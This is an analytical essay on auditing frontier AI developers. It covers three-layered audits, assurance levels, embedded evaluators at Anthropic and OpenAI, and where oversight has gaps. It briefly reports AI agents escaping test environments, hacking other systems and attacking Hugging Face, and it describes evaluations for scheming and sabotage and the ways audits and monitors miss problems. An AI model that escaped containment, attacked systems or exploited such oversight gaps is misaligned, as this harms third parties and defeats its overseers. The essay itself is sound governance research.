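"Layered" AI auditing can refer to layers of auditors, as in the three lines model, or to layers of things to audit. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) use the second sense in *Auditing large language models* and deliberately leave open who should do the auditing.

"Auditing Large Language Models: A Three-Layered Approach" proposes governance audits of the company that builds a language model, model audits before its release, and application audits of products built on it. A governance audit reviews how the company manages development, records its design choices, and maps who is responsible for what. A model audit tests characteristics such as performance, robustness, truthfulness, and how easily someone could extract private training data. An application audit checks whether a product is legal and fits the model's intended use, and follows its effects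 on people after release. Some harms are visible only at this stage, because a remark that is acceptable in a novel-writing tool may be unacceptable in a hiring tool.

The audits inform one another. A model audit might find that a model is unreliable on medical questions, and the auditors of a health app would then check whether its designers had allowed for that. The app auditors' findings should go back to the model's developer, and governance auditors should check that the developer uses them. Mökander and colleagues want outsiders to carry out all three kinds of audit, because internal audits carry a greater risk of collusion and managers can ignore them. A different outside organisation could do each kind, since few have the skills for all three.

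An assurance map needs both kinds of layer. The things to audit help divide a large risk into rows that somebody can check, and the three lines help identify the providers for the columns. In the invented map below, a developer has divided up the risk that criminals use its coding assistant to break into computer networks. As on the payments company's map, 0 means no check and 3 means a full test.

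| What needs checking | Research and product leads | Risk and legal teams | Internal audit | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: did the right people approve the release, on good evidence? | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Model: how much can it help an attacker? | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Application: does the coding assistant block attackers? | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the product's own managers have tested the coding assistant, but the board would not learn this from a summary organized only by what was audited or only by who did the auditing. The first would accurately report that governance, model and application had each received a rating of at least 2, and the second that all four groups had done serious work.

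### How much confidence an audit gives

The numbers in such a map need a scale because "an outside evaluator tested the model" can mean anything from a few weeks of questions to years of full access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish these cases. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, works at the research institute AVERI.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors can use | What they still take on trust |
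|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, a few interviews | Most of what the company tells them |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Partial access to model internals, decision records, interviews across the company | That their samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and training data, continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
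| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | That nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might report having reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules. The AAL-2 report is much more useful because it covers the company's conduct as well as the model's behaviour. AAL-4 is for cases where even a very suspicious party must be able to rely on the result, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

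Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year, and thought the two higher levels might follow in 2027 if investment began soon. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from its models among the first AAL-1 audits. Gomez and colleagues note that METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about a detailed list of assumptions and mostly did not inspect the sensitive evidence itself.

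The higher levels also examine more of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor assesses one part of a developer correctly but misjudges the whole. An audit of the public chatbot may miss a riskier model that only staff use. The company may loosen a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm once it is connected to other tools. Even if the public service is well defended, thieves may be able to copy the weights from a poorly defended server.

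These levels would work well as ratings for the outside evaluator's column of an assurance map but fit the other columns badly, because they are defined for third-party auditors and require more independence at each step. By AAL-3, someone other than the developer must pay the auditor. An internal auditor might have the same access as an AAL-3 auditor and still be paid by the developer, so a map that covers both should record access and independence separately.

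## What a map of AI assurance would show

Outsiders used to check AI developers mainly by testing models shortly before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI named the American and British AI safety institutes and three private testers: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. These tests continue, and Apollo's *Scheming research* page lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage.

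Testing a nearly finished model comes too late to catch some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked a company that hosts AI models. The incident arose much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have caught it. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies.

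### The new evaluators and their terms

Anthropic has given outsiders the most access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

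Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can also verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments.

Accenture's independence is doubtful. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that no customer has a larger deployment of its coding agent, Claude Code, than Accenture. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet.

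OpenAI chose four organisations for a pilot, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November 2026. Their assignments differ:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
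- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will include failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. It accepts no payment from OpenAI.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

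Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to assurance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares it to contract work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September, but the assessors did not get it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list.

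Certification firms check information security at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both hold certificates under the ISO and SOC 2 standards. But Gomez and colleagues found little evidence in December 2025 that any assurance extended to companywide governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

Schuett knew of no frontier developer with an internal audit function in 2024, and no public evidence has emerged since then that any developer has one covering AI risk. A company preparing to go public, as Anthropic is, may create one to audit its accounts, but this would provide little assurance about AI risk unless the auditors also examined the models.

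### What the EU code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes close to requiring an internal audit function. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic and OpenAI have done so. Commitment 8 of the code deals with who is responsible for "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. It separates four responsibilities, which a company can allocate as follows:

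| Responsibility | Who could hold it | Equivalent in an ordinary company |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | First line |
| Support and monitoring | An executive outside the core business, such as a chief risk officer | Second line |
| Assurance | A chief audit executive, with an internal audit team or equivalent | Third line |
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | Audit or risk committee |

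Assurance providers must tell the board, or an equivalent body, whether the company's risk process is adequate. Gomez and colleagues point out that the code lets the company decide who does this work and how it is organized, and puts no direct obligations on outside assurers. A developer could therefore comply without drawing a map of who checks what.

The code matters more now that the Commission can enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate their models, restrict access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026).

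### A map for Anthropic

Anthropic is a useful example because METR has reviewed it several times. The map below has no numerical ratings because public documents rarely show how thorough a check was. A blank means no public evidence of a check was found, though one may exist.

| What needs checking | Managers and researchers | Internal reviewers | Internal audit | METR | Other outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
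| Dangerous-capability tests | Risk reports | Draft review of a report on sabotage | | Its own tests, and reviews of the risk reports | UK institute; SecureBio; Accenture (planned) |
| Security of model weights | Account of stronger protections | | | | General security certificates |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Risk report | | | Reviews of internal agents and of AI's effect on research speed | |
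| Containment of agents under test | Disclosure of escapes | | | | European Commission (investigation planned) |
| Compliance with the safety framework | Risk reports | | | Review of one warning threshold | Accenture (planned) |
| Accuracy of reports to the board | | | | | |

The row for dangerous capabilities is the fullest. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute mentions in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat one of the institute's simulated networks in April. Anthropic's internal review is known only because an outsider, METR, saw it. When METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic shared a draft review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team and answered more than two dozen questions.

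METR also supplies most of the public evidence on AI companies' internal use of their models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. As recently as December 2025, Gomez and colleagues described internal use as largely outside the scope of external assurance.

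This leaves the map heavily dependent on one organisation. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The paper quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. These ties have not kept serious criticism out of METR's reviews. But if METR misjudged the risks of internal use, the map has no other outside reviewer in that row who might notice.

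Containment is a clearer gap. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Citing Bloomberg, it also reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The map therefore has disclosure and a possible investigation after the failure, but no independent check before it. Somebody at Anthropic may well inspect test environments before each run. If so, the board should know who does this and whether that person also runs the tests.

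Assurance over the security of model weights is easy to overrate, because a certificate for general information security may cover passwords, laptops and backups without showing whether a determined thief could copy a model.

The last row is blank, and there is some reason to worry about it. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same report gave a central estimate just under two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement may have been true, but it sounded more certain than the private one. A board that receives summaries from management should want somebody to compare them with the originals.

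A map of OpenAI would look somewhat better in this row. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could then compare them with what executives have told it.

### How much another reviewer adds

Adding reviewers to a row helps less when they rely on each other's work. Suppose that each reviewer misses 20% of the flaws in a safety process. If their misses are independent, so that one reviewer's miss does not make another's more likely, three reviewers will all miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of the flaws, or 0.8%. If the third relies on the second without retesting anything, only two reviews have taken place, and 4% of the flaws get through.

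If 5% of the flaws lie where no reviewer looks, adding more reviewers will not find them. The share of flaws that everyone misses is *b* + (1 − *b*)*mⁿ*, where *b* is the share of flaws in the blind spot, *m* is the share of the remaining flaws that each reviewer misses, and *n* is the number of independent reviewers.

| Arrangement | Flaws that everyone misses |
|---|---|
| Three independent reviewers, no blind spot | 0.8% |
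| The third relies on the second, no blind spot | 4% |
| Three independent reviewers, 5% blind spot | 5.76% |
| Four independent reviewers, 5% blind spot | 5.15% |
| Three independent reviewers, 2.5% blind spot | 3.28% |

Halving the blind spot helps about four times as much as hiring the fourth reviewer. These numbers are only illustrative because nobody knows the real miss rates, but under the formula, no number of reviewers can bring the total below *b*.

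Real reviewers are not fully independent either, if only because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half the flaws are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones. The average miss rate is still 20%, but three reviewers working separately would all miss 2.15% of the flaws instead of 0.8%, and nearly all of those would be hard ones.

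Reviewers may also make the same error for the same reason, such as a shared threat model. OpenAI's four assessors all work on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. If theft of the model weights is the more likely disaster, all four could assess their areas well and still miss it.

Restricted access has a similar effect if a developer gives every assessor the same selection of models, logs and staff, as with the dairy's edited logs. Reviews can also share evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reuses material from its earlier sabotage review, including the internal draft and Anthropic's answers. This saves work, but a mistake in those answers could affect both reviews.

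AI tools are a newer shared cause. Evaluators increasingly have more transcripts than people can read, and they may use similar models to read them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Two evaluators who buy their AI reviewers from different suppliers may therefore be less independent than they expect.

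A good map would record which evidence, threat models and AI tools each provider used. Two high ratings from teams that read the same logs with the same model deserve less confidence than the grid suggests.

### Where combined assurance fits AI badly

Combined assurance developed in companies, where checking the same control three times is usually a waste. Schuett argues that for catastrophic risks, AI developers should prefer too much coverage to gaps. Unnecessary tests waste time and money, but a missed flaw could kill people. A chief audit executive who cuts duplicate tests to save 25 days may therefore be taking a risk that the savings don't justify.

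Defenders of combined assurance can reply that it does not require companies to remove every overlap. A board can pay for three independent tests of a dangerous capability and use the map to check that they are independent. Skilled evaluators are also scarce. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and staff who spend a week on a fourth review of alignment cannot spend it on a first review of containment. Schuett's advice therefore seems right for deciding when to stop testing, but a developer still needs a map to decide where to test next. For the gravest risks, assurers could share definitions and timetables but run their own tests.

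Another difficulty is that combined assurance mainly serves the board, while AI audits are also meant to inform regulators and people outside the company whom a failure would harm. Boards of AI developers are also not always well separated from management. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for a stock-market listing, names its president as chair of the board and its chief executive as a director. An independent trust generally has the authority to elect a majority of the directors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

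The usual answer is that a better-informed board can give the public better information, which is also an aim of the recent King codes. This works if the board wants to publish bad news. Otherwise outsiders need their own access to the evidence, such as through METR's right to publish or the Commission's power to evaluate models.

A single integrated report could also hide disagreement. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research was very low but did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. A staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small, and Anthropic's summary counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

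The August report produced another dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An integrated report could have accurately stated that Anthropic and its outside reviewer both considered the risk low, yet omitted the dispute over the threshold, which a board most needed to discuss.

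A joint report can include dissents, much as a court publishes minority opinions. But the report's editor decides how much space a dissent gets, and assurers who must agree on a text may soften their views before anyone outside sees them. It would be safer for each assurer to write and publish its own conclusions first. The chief audit executive could then combine them for the board, listing the disagreements and linking to each original. The directors would have some extra reading, but they would still have one account of the risks, and outsiders could check whether it was fair.

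Confidentiality may prevent one assessment team from telling another what it has already found, if the limits on what assessors can publish also apply between them. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern in a report about speeding up AI research. At OpenAI, Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that only staff use. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

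A map needs less information than a full report, however. It can show that somebody tested a model in October, what access they had and how thorough the testing was, without revealing the results. Several assessors have already negotiated the right to disclose these details. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of Apollo's work. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

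The public could draw a rough map from such disclosures, and a board committee with the unredacted findings could draw a much better one. Neither map would show what a developer had kept from all its assessors. Someone with wider access would have to look for that, most obviously an internal auditor who reports to the board.
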